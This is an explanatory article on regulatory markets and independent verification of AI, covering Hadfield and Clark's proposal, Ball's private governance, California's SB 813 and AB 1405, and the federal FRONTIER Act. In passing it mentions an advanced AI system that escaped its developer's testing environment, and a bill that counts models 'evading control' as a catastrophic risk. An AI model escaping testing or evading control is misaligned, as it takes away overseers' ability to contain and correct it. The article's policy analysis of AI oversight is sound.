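# Regulatory markets in AI policy: California's SB 813, independent verification organizations and third-party AI assurance

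## The regulatory markets proposal and how it reached legislators

In a regulatory market, a government decides what regulation must achieve, licenses private regulators to achieve it, and requires companies to buy the services of one of them. The regulators compete for customers. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments regulate artificial intelligence this way. Variants of the idea have since reached several US legislatures, and one, California's SB 813, became law in September 2026.

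The proposal exists in three versions. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) is a preprint that first appeared in December 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) is broader, and a law journal article also titled *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes the mechanism in the most detail. Neither author is disinterested, because such a scheme would regulate Clark's company and Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI when the first two versions came out.

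### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark start from what they call a technical deficit. Legislatures and agencies work with statutes, written regulations and court decisions, which translate poorly into controls on AI systems. European Union law, for example, requires providers of general-purpose AI to assess systemic risks to health, safety and society, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Governments mostly hope that standard-setting organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) will fill in the detail, but Hadfield and Clark think they won't. The main ISO standard for managing AI requires a business to adopt an AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records, but it leaves the business to decide what fairness means and how to test for it.

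Handing the work to industry also creates a democratic deficit. Most members of ISO's technical committees are engineers employed by the companies that will adopt the standards, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark bought fourteen AI standards for about $2,500, under a license that forbade sharing them. Few people object when the standards cover screw threads, but choosing statistical measures of bias means making decisions about discrimination that otherwise belong to courts and accountable regulators. On this view, more open committees would not solve the problem, because the choices are political.

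The second argument is more persuasive for some risks than for others. Hadfield and Clark grant that private engineers could write safety standards for steam boilers without democratic oversight, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Everyone also agrees that AI should not help terrorists make biological weapons. The remaining political questions in that case are how much risk to accept, and how much usefulness to give up or delay to accept for safety.

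### How the market works

The government first sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private organizations, for-profit or nonprofit, then apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The companies to be regulated, which Hadfield and Clark call targets, must contract with a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. The contract and the government's authorization allow the regulator to write rules for its customer, demand data, impose requirements and collect fines. The government audits the regulators and can suspend, restrict or revoke their licenses.

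Performance-based regulation, an older technique, also sets a required result and leaves the method open, but the regulated company works out the method itself. In a regulatory market, an independent firm works it out, and proponents hope that profit will draw investors and engineers into building better regulatory tools. For example, a firm regulating self-driving cars might use machine learning on the vehicles' data to detect dangerous behavior before a crash. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies could develop such tools even if they could hire the right people, because governments are not set up to take the financial risks.

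The 2026 article applies the scheme to red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI model to find its weaknesses. The government would announce a date by which developers of the most capable models must hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license applicants based on the general principle that their work must justify high confidence that a model will not help non-state actors produce biological toxins. The group would decide what counts as "high confidence," re-examine licensees often at first, and add specific metrics as knowledge improved.

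Five features define the model:

1. **Outcomes:** government sets the results that regulation must achieve.
2. **Licensing:** government licenses private regulators to achieve them.
3. **Competition:** the private regulators compete for customers.
4. **Compulsory purchase:** regulated companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator.
5. **Supervision:** government monitors the private regulators and can revoke their licenses.

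A law can have some of these without the others. For example, if a statute lets companies choose their own auditors to check compliance with detailed government rules, it requires them to buy audits but does not create a market in methods of regulation.

The 2019 version already contained all five features, and later versions mostly changed the argument around them. It used the example of commercial drones whose image-recognition software an attacker might fool, and included case studies of private regulation elsewhere that the later versions shorten or drop. The 2023 version introduced the term "democratic deficit". In it, Hadfield and Clark also argued that AI disrupts regulation itself. For example, rules for approving medical devices are designed for devices that stay the same after approval. The 2026 article adds the red-teaming example and a discussion of China. It is also more open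 about the model's limits, conceding that it "cannot fix a lack of political will" to regulate. In a separate essay, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) discusses regulatory markets alongside two other legal mechanisms, registration systems for frontier models and for autonomous AI agents.

### Better methods or lower standards

Suppose a government requires that no more than one in a thousand expert attempts to extract usable weapons instructions from an AI model succeed. A developer can choose between two licensed regulators. Regulator A employs biologists to attack the model by hand, which takes six weeks and costs $3 million. Regulator B has trained another AI system to generate the attacks and uses biologists only to judge the answers, which takes two weeks and costs $1 million. If B's tests are as thorough as A's, the developer can move to B without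 reducing the public's protection, and A has to find a better method or lose its business.

But B could also have cut its price by running fewer and easier attacks. The developer gets the same approval sooner and has no commercial reason to question the testing. A loses customers because its tests are thorough, so it trims them too. Both regulators report that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, but the weaker tests make those figures poor evidence of how well the systems resist attack.

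Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but never on how well they meet public goals, which the license fixes. This depends entirely on government oversight. Without strong oversight, they wrote in the first version, private regulators "may only 'compete' by lowering their standards." They therefore want governments to measure results themselves and credibly threaten to revoke the license of any regulator that lowers its standards to win business. They expect the market to make this oversight easier in some ways. A government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, it could compare their data, and each regulator would have a motive to expose a rival that cheats.

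Clark and Hadfield draw a lesson about oversight from credit rating agencies. From 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave certain agencies official status without supervising them, and it shielded them from lawsuits over their ratings. A 2006 law increased the SEC's powers but forbade it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. In 2008, securities with the highest ratings turned to junk almost overnight. By then, financial rules depended so heavily on the ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval was hard to believe. Clark and Hadfield draw a similar lesson from the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated safety checks to staff whom Boeing managed, and government inspectors had warned for years that such delegated work was thinly supervised. In 2014, one official responsible for nearly 400 people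 doing this work at manufacturers reviewed nine of them.

The more hopeful precedents are only partly reassuring. Under an international program for medical devices, regulators in five countries accept a single audit by an approved private auditor, and the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. But the auditors check compliance with standards that may be highly prescriptive, and according to the preprint, it was too early to judge the results. The closest match to the full model is the system England and Wales adopted for legal services in 2007, in which a public board oversees several approved regulators of lawyers. Those regulators barely compete, because a solicitor who wanted a different one would usually have to retrain for another branch of the profession, and they went on working much as they had before.

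Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that in frontier AI, with only two or three developers of a given type of system, there may be too little business to support several regulators. Outcomes are also harder to observe than in driving, where a government can count crashes. A government cannot wait for a biological attack to find out whether a red-teaming company did its job, so it has to judge the company's methods, as the expert group in the 2026 example does. That requires much of the technical knowledge whose absence motivated the proposal. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit experts and pay for oversight, and claim only that a regulatory market might reduce the burden.

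### Ball's private governance

The version that appealed to legislators replaced the obligation to buy regulation with a reward. In April 2025 the policy researcher Dean Ball, then a fellow of the nonprofit Fathom, published a plan for what he calls private governance, built on certification and audits. An audit is an outside examination of an AI system or its developer against stated requirements. Certification is a formal statement, usually made after an audit, that the requirements are met. Assurance, the British government's preferred term, is broader than either and covers any measuring, evaluating and communicating of whether an AI system is trustworthy. All three are narrower than the role of Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, which could also fine its customers.

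Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a legislature authorize a commission to license private standard-setting bodies. Developers may opt in, and those that do must meet the security and safety standards of the body they choose, which audits them every year. In return, they gain immunity (a "safe harbor") from tort suits, which are civil claims for harm, when someone else misuses their models. A developer loses the immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The immunity does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, or claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball's shorter version, *Putting Private Governance into Action*, published in Hyperdimensional, offers developers broader immunity, covering all tort liability in the state.

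Ball defends the trade by arguing that lawsuits govern AI badly. Judges and juries without technical training would write the first real safety standards, case by case, and plaintiffs would pursue the richest company in the chain whether or not it was the most at fault. Ball also compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers are not liable for what customers do with them. However, tort liability, unlike certification, depends on the outcome, so a developer that might have to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers that no certifier's checklist mentions. Ball replies that liability can also have the opposite effect, since a company that discovers an unlikely but costly danger may keep quiet so that it can later argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Ball does allow for weaker protection above some threshold, perhaps $500 million in property damage, where the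 immunity could be replaced by a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume the developer had exercised reasonable care until evidence showed otherwise.

Ball's plan keeps licensing, competition and supervision but drops the requirement that companies buy regulatory services. It also leaves government little role in setting the required outcomes, because the private bodies write the standards and Ball would deny the commission broad rulemaking power. Lawmakers could set numerical targets later, once data on incidents existed. Until then, much of the democratic deficit that troubled Hadfield and Clark would remain.

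Ball's proposal includes a distinctive safeguard against lax private regulators. If the commission revokes a private body's license, every developer certified by that body loses its immunity, so careful companies have a reason to avoid a lenient certifier. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and means it only for serious misconduct. Its bluntness may be a weakness, because a commission may hesitate to strip several major companies of legal protection at once when some of them are blameless. The rating agencies showed that a threat does little to deter when nobody expects the government to carry it out. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, a sympathetic reply, Leicht saw other limits, including how the plan would fare with transformative AI systems and once AI becomes a matter of national security.

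### Fathom and the voluntary model

Fathom took the idea into state politics. It launched in San Francisco in July 2024 with $25 million, according to Fathom (2024). The following January, Fathom (2025) named Ball among its first fellows and assigned him private governance as his subject. Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* describes the organization as a nonprofit "funded by philanthropists" that takes no donations from corporations, including frontier AI labs. It does not name the philanthropists, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether any of them have personal stakes in AI companies.

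Fathom's first major initiative was a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems or their developers. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, describes the general design. Government defines the outcomes, on subjects such as biological risk, child safety or self-harm, and several IVOs compete for licenses to verify each one. Each IVO must submit a plan showing that its methods are independent and adequate to the risk. The IVOs design and run the tests. Government can revoke a license if the plan proves misleading, if the IVO loses its independence, or if technical change makes its methods obsolete.

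This restores the government-set outcomes that Ball's plan had largely left out, but not the requirement that developers buy regulatory services. Hadfield and Freedman expect developers to seek verification because it would strengthen their position in court, insurers could charge them less, and public and corporate buyers could insist on it. A bill in Ohio, for example, would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. According to *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*, on the California State Senate's site, Freedman hoped that states would copy one another and produce a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal."

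Making participation voluntary limits how strict a verifier can be, because developers can stay under the existing system as well as switch to a competitor. No verifier can demand more than the legal protection and good reputation are worth to developers. Ball welcomes voluntary participation as a test of whether the new system beats the old one. It is a larger concession for Hadfield and Clark. Their first paper allowed that a regulatory market might begin as a voluntary industry scheme, but as a trial, with a plan for handing oversight to a public agency. The essay with Freedman still maintains that only government can set mandatory baselines for everyone.

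The academic papers' influence on this model is well documented. Ball calls the 2023 paper one of the largest sources of inspiration for private governance. Hadfield is a senior adviser to Fathom, and Hadfield's essay with Freedman presents IVOs as one way to apply the logic of regulatory markets. Hadfield and Freedman also defended the approach on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman, 2026), where they addressed the concern about a race to the bottom. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that Fathom might pursue state policy on similar lines, but denied having drafted, edited or reviewed any bill.

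Other links between Hadfield and Clark's proposal and legislation are weaker. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield once directed, brought 33 experts together in April 2024 to work out how regulatory markets might operate, as it describes in *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* This shows only that experts were interested in the idea. Governments also used private inspectors and certifiers long before anyone applied the idea to AI, so a bill that calls for outside audits may not have been influenced by Hadfield and Clark.

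## California's SB 813, from liability shield to voluntary framework

SB 813 has unusually clear links to the original proposal, because Fathom sponsored it and Hadfield signed a letter supporting it. It began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and official analyses. On March 26 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced its entire text with a plan for certifying AI. Over the next seventeen months the bill lost its legal protection for developers, then its certificates, and finally the state commission that would have set standards.

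### The liability shield

Under the March 2025 version, California's Attorney General would approve private certifiers, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). An applicant would have to submit a plan for auditing AI systems and dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the Attorney General found that the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk," the applicant could certify AI models and applications for three years, and then reapply.

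Certification was an affirmative defense to lawsuits over injury or property damage. A defendant who proved that an MRO had certified the system at the time of the harm would win, even if the defendant had been careless, unless there was intentional misconduct. Ball's plan was less generous, because a reckless or grossly negligent developer would lose its immunity. The bill protected both the developer of a certified system and companies that used it.

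State control over the MROs was weak. The Attorney General had to approve at least one MRO, could not modify its plan, and relied on the MRO to audit its own independence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the first hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned that MROs competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. It also described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO." Fathom had told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify, and that it was one of them. Fathom does not appear to have responded publicly to the description. Its refusal of corporate donations does not rule out a conflict of interest, because an MRO could earn money from certification.

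Fathom (2025) published an open letter supporting the bill, signed by 21 scholars and policy experts, including Hadfield, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. They argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, but that independent experts accountable to the state could keep revising safety standards. Developers would join voluntarily in return for "certain legal protections," and the standards would be public, unlike the ISO standards that Hadfield and Clark had to buy. The letter does not discuss what people injured by AI would lose because of these protections.

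The bill's critics objected mainly to the liability shield. Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, pointed out that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. It argued that a developer could cite its compliance with an MRO's good standards without any new law, and that injured people should not lose their claims because of poor ones. The Children's Advocacy Institute and two technology watchdog groups argued that companies make products safe partly to avoid lawsuits. They wanted legislators to remove the shield and require AI developers to accept regulation. They also noted that a developer would keep its immunity even while the Attorney General was taking steps to remove the MRO that had certified it.

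Industry groups also opposed the bill, but for other reasons. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, wanted California to build on the work of established bodies such as ISO. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise and that the bill didn't define terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". Both groups feared that MROs would exclude industry, although the scholars' letter said that MROs would include industry leaders. In the passages the committee quotes, neither group objects to the immunity.

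The committee contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill. The committee wrote that SB 1047 set a floor while SB 813 set a ceiling, since developers need only do enough to stay certified. But the voluntary approach had political advantages. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that narrower proposals were winning over opponents of a broader one from the previous year.

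### One death under three rules

The Judiciary Committee illustrated the shield with a hypothetical case. A developer obtains certification for a self-driving application and sells the application to a company that runs a vehicle fleet. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the vehicles on public streets, and one kills a pedestrian.

Under the affirmative defense, the pedestrian's family cannot recover damages from either company. The fleet company knew of the danger but did not intend to kill anyone. The MRO might lose its state approval, but that would not compensate the family. The committee thought the rule would also discourage companies from investigating certified systems, since evidence that they knew of a danger might be used to show intent. The same rule would have stopped a family from suing over a certified chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide.

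McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, and the committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025. The presumption protected only developers, so the family could sue the fleet company as though no certificate existed, and the company's knowledge of the safety problems would be strong evidence against it. In the claim against the developer, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care until the family produced admissible evidence to the contrary, such as internal tests in which the software failed to detect people at night. This was much weaker protection than the original defense, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway.

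The final law has no presumption. An audit of an AI system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. The developer can present the audit as a sign of care, and the family can reply that the auditor never tested night driving or that the developer changed the software afterwards. The fleet company can also mention the audit, but it still has to explain why it ignored the problems it saw. Consumer Attorneys had described existing law in similar terms, so the final rule gives developers little new legal reason to pay for verification.

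### A commission, then two tiers of standards

Even with the presumption, the bill stalled in 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews costs, warned that it would mean extra work for the state Department of Justice and more complex trials. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the committee held the bill on May 23.

McNerney returned in January 2026 with a version that removed the liability provision. It also replaced the Attorney General with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission and the MROs with IVOs. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), IVOs would still submit plans, certify systems and withdraw certificates. The changes matched earlier demands from consumer and child-safety groups, which had wanted the shield removed, and from the Chamber, which had wanted a more technically qualified body than the Attorney General's office.

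TechNet now complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives." The complaint was fair because the bill neither required developers to seek certification nor gave them legal protection if they did. Fathom compared IVOs to LEED, the green-building certification scheme, and to the board that writes US accounting standards. LEED shows that some companies will pay for a voluntary certificate. The accounting comparison is weaker because companies listed on US stock exchanges have to follow accounting rules. The Senate passed the bill 31–7 on January 27.

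In June McNerney rewrote it again. The new text said nothing about certificates and told the commission to publish two tiers of standards:

- **Minimum compliance standards** would test whether an AI system met the requirements of existing state law.
- **Advanced safety standards** would test whether it substantially exceeded those requirements, followed emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable safety outcomes.

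IVOs would be auditors qualified to apply the advanced standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) called them "effectively super-auditors." Outside experts could propose advanced standards, which the commission would evaluate. This gave government a larger role in defining good results than it had in the 2025 versions, under which private certifiers wrote the standards. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, supported the bill on the grounds that the state would set outcomes and independent experts would verify them.

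Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the governor would appoint too many of the commissioners, and McNerney agreed to let the leadership of each legislative house appoint one. The Chamber argued that no seven people could have the expertise to oversee standards for healthcare, finance, transportation and every other industry that uses AI, whereas standards organizations draw on thousands of specialists. TechNet added that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes, so companies might face incompatible definitions of best practice. The committee suggested more staff or specialist working groups. It also added the rule that audits are relevant but not conclusive in court.

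In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission would have ongoing costs "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars." The California Department of Technology warned that the commission's standards might conflict with its own work under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. On August 24 McNerney deleted the commission and both tiers of standards. The legislative analyses do not explain why, though the cost and the doubts about expertise are plausible reasons. The change removed what some supporters had valued most. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, had praised the bill for creating a permanent body that could keep standards up to date.

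### The missing auditors

By then California legislators had tried several times to require AI audits. A draft of SB 53 would have made large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary for the audit, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General. Legislators removed the clause before SB 53 became law. They also cut audit requirements from a law on companion chatbots and from a bill on AI in healthcare.

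The Assembly privacy committee looked for an explanation in a letter from the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups opposing AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors. The groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the absence of rules about who could perform audits, what standards auditors should use and how to keep them independent, rather than a lack of interest in audits.

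Industry had complained that legislators could not require audits because there was no auditing profession. This became an argument for SB 813 and AB 1405, through which the state could first help to create one. McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, presented their bills as complementary.

The committee inferred its explanation from one lobbying letter, and later events only partly support it. TechNet and the Chamber kept objecting when the two bills offered rules for auditors, arguing that California should not make such rules on its own. Illinois also enacted a mandate in 2026, which shows that one can pass before the profession is mature. Still, the gap the trade groups described is real, because a legal duty to hire an auditor achieves little if nobody competent is available, and few firms will train auditors without customers.

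### What SB 813 now does

Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, must publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs and develop procedures for suspending or removing them, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets no date for approving the first IVO.

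An IVO can be a person, partnership, company, nonprofit or academic institution. It must be an AI auditor that the agency has recognized for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the metrics and methods for those assessments. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and can manage conflicts of interest. In designing procedures for removing IVOs, it must consider false statements, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity.

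An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The IVO must also be free of the company's control and have no "operational or management dependence" on it. The August 24 version also barred financial dependence, but two days later McNerney removed that restriction and added the payment rule. The final wording is more realistic for a private market, but a verifier that earns most of its income from one developer would not clearly violate it.

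The agency must also set up working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which partly addresses industry's complaint about exclusion. The agency then reports the groups' findings to the Legislature.

Each IVO must report annually on its standards and methods, and on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information if it describes and justifies the redactions. The 2025 version had also required MROs to report the combined results of their assessments and whether developers had fixed the problems they found. Without this information, the state will struggle to tell whether an IVO's assessments are as thorough as its written procedures.

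The law states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. It also requires no specific safety outcomes. Of the five features of a regulatory market, it therefore provides only licensing and some supervision, though competition could develop if enough IVOs and customers appear.

### The auditor registry

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It applies to "covered AI audits," which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. By January 1, 2029, the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors, charge fees to cover its costs and provide a way for people to report misconduct. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text.

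Registration is less selective than approval as an IVO. An auditor has to list its certifications and describe its services, procedures and the standards it uses, but the state does not first test its expertise. The law concentrates on how auditors behave once registered:

- They cannot audit systems or controls that they materially helped to design or operate.
- They cannot assign someone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous twelve months.
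- They cannot seek a job with the company while taking part in the audit.
- Their reports must state what they did not examine and any important gaps in their access or evidence.
- They must keep their records for at least ten years.

The 2025 version would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final law lifts the restriction as soon as the person's part in the audit ends, so an auditor could still audit a company while hoping to work there afterward. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting the independence and reporting requirements, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The agency can remove other auditors from the registry for violations, after giving them a chance to contest the decision or correct the problem.

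The two laws overlap awkwardly. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But it also says that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. SB 813 is probably meant to let an IVO specialize in testing models for danger, and to require it to join the AB 1405 registry only if it also sells compliance audits.

Anthropic drew this distinction in its letter supporting SB 813, writing that ordinary auditors would assess a developer's internal controls, while IVOs would test the models themselves and "check the homework" of the developer. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic therefore supported SB 813's voluntary framework partly as preparation for mandatory testing.

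The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, was the only opponent listed in the final Senate analysis. It considered a state scheme premature and did not think the bill ensured that IVOs would be competent. It preferred national and international accreditation, along with internal tools such as impact assessments. It also objected that the bill did not define the "identified standards" that would matter in court. It argued that if juries learn that some developers commission audits, they may come to expect audits from all developers. That could give developers a reason to hire an IVO after all, depending on how courts treat the evidence.

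These objections persuaded few legislators. The Assembly passed the bill 67–6 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day with no votes against. LegiScan lists the Senate vote as 37–0 in the bill's official history but 39–0 in the roll call on the same page.

McNerney called the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Newsom used the signing to call for "robust, national regulations," according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step toward audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit." The California agency, however, has until 2028 to publish its criteria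 for IVOs and until 2029 to open the auditor registry.

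## Verification laws and bills in other states and Congress

SB 813 creates a way to approve verifiers but does not require developers to use them. Illinois, by contrast, makes developers buy audits without licensing auditors. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

### Studies, pilots and mandates in the states

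In April 2026, Virginia became the first state to pass a law on IVOs, but the law only orders a study. It passed 84–14 in one chamber and 40–0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026). The act, Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine whether an IVO framework is feasible, what it would cost, and whether measurable indicators of risk exist. If the commission favors a framework, it must also consider whether a state agency could license IVOs. A more ambitious bill before the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs directly.

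The study was due on November 1, 2026, but the commission, known as JCOTS, does not appear to have published it. JCOTS had scheduled its last meeting of the year for November 4. Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate* that the commission's chair, Delegate Cliff Hayes, said in October that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. Hayes, who also introduced the House version of the law, was responding to a different commission's recommendations, so his remark is little evidence about the IVO study.

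Connecticut followed in May with a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts verify them, as Fathom describes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Up to five IVOs can take part. Their certification helps a developer in court but doesn't give it full immunity, which is a weaker form of the legal benefit that California removed. Accounts differ on whether the pilot is in HB 5222 or SB 5. Ohio's HB 628, which offers the same rebuttable presumption that SB 813 did for part of 2025, does not appear to have passed.

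Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor every year. It also sets rules on auditors' access to information and on publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. But no official judges an auditor's competence in advance, and auditors have no license that could be revoked for poor work. Bramwell (2026), in *Column*, objected that the law depends on a profession that does not yet exist.

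New York may go further than Illinois. A proposed successor to its frontier developer law, the RAISE Act, would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### From a 300-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It already included a licensing requirement for IVOs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). The nearly 300-page draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing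 that provision, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with four cosponsors from both parties. It keeps the IVOs and narrows the conflict with state law to a few subjects. The draft had given a role in the IVO system to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced models, and authorized $100 million a year for it. The bill gives that role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and authorizes no comparable sum.

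The changes won over some critics. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written," described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." In the sponsors' press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin pointed to an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

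The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sorts developers into three tiers based on their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
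| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; buy an annual compliance audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed IVO |

King notes a gap in these definitions. A developer has to meet both financial thresholds, so a research venture with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion on AI and avoid the IVO requirement and even a compliance audit. King also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

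### Compliance and adequacy

The compliance auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether that framework and the developer's overall practices reduce catastrophic risk enough.

Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that scores above 60% on a set of questions about making pathogens, and a developer releases a model that scores 55%. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the test and respected the limit. The IVO has to assess whether the questions cover the steps at which would-be attackers usually fail, whether 60% is too high, and whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out everything the model knew, so the developer could pass the audit but fail the IVO's assessment. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should rule out those with almost no content, but a framework can cover every required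 topic and still be inadequate.

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

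The government sets this outcome but defines it loosely, with no upper limit on risk. A model expected to bring great benefits could therefore be allowed to pose more danger than a less useful one. The bill also requires IVOs to estimate benefits, which experts in biological weapons or cybersecurity are not specially qualified to do. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to decide how much danger the public should accept in exchange for useful technology. Under the bill, private assessors would make much of that decision, within whatever minimum requirements the Under Secretary sets for assessments.

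### Licenses, access and penalties

To get a license, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe and check corrections, and how its methods would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise, much like the expert group in Hadfield and Clark's red-teaming example.

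The Under Secretary must revoke a license on the three grounds in Hadfield and Freedman's design: a misleading plan, lost independence or obsolete methods. The clause on conflicts of interest follows a licensing bill from the Virginia General Assembly almost word for word, which suggests a shared source. The federal bill adds another ground for revocation, which applies when models an IVO verified do not achieve acceptable risk reduction, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

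Developers must promptly give IVOs the access to unredacted records, systems and staff that the assessment reasonably requires. Developers can impose only narrow confidentiality and security rules, and the IVO must disclose any material limit on its work. Compliance auditors would also see unredacted material, though a developer could require them to read it on company premises and forbid them to take notes.

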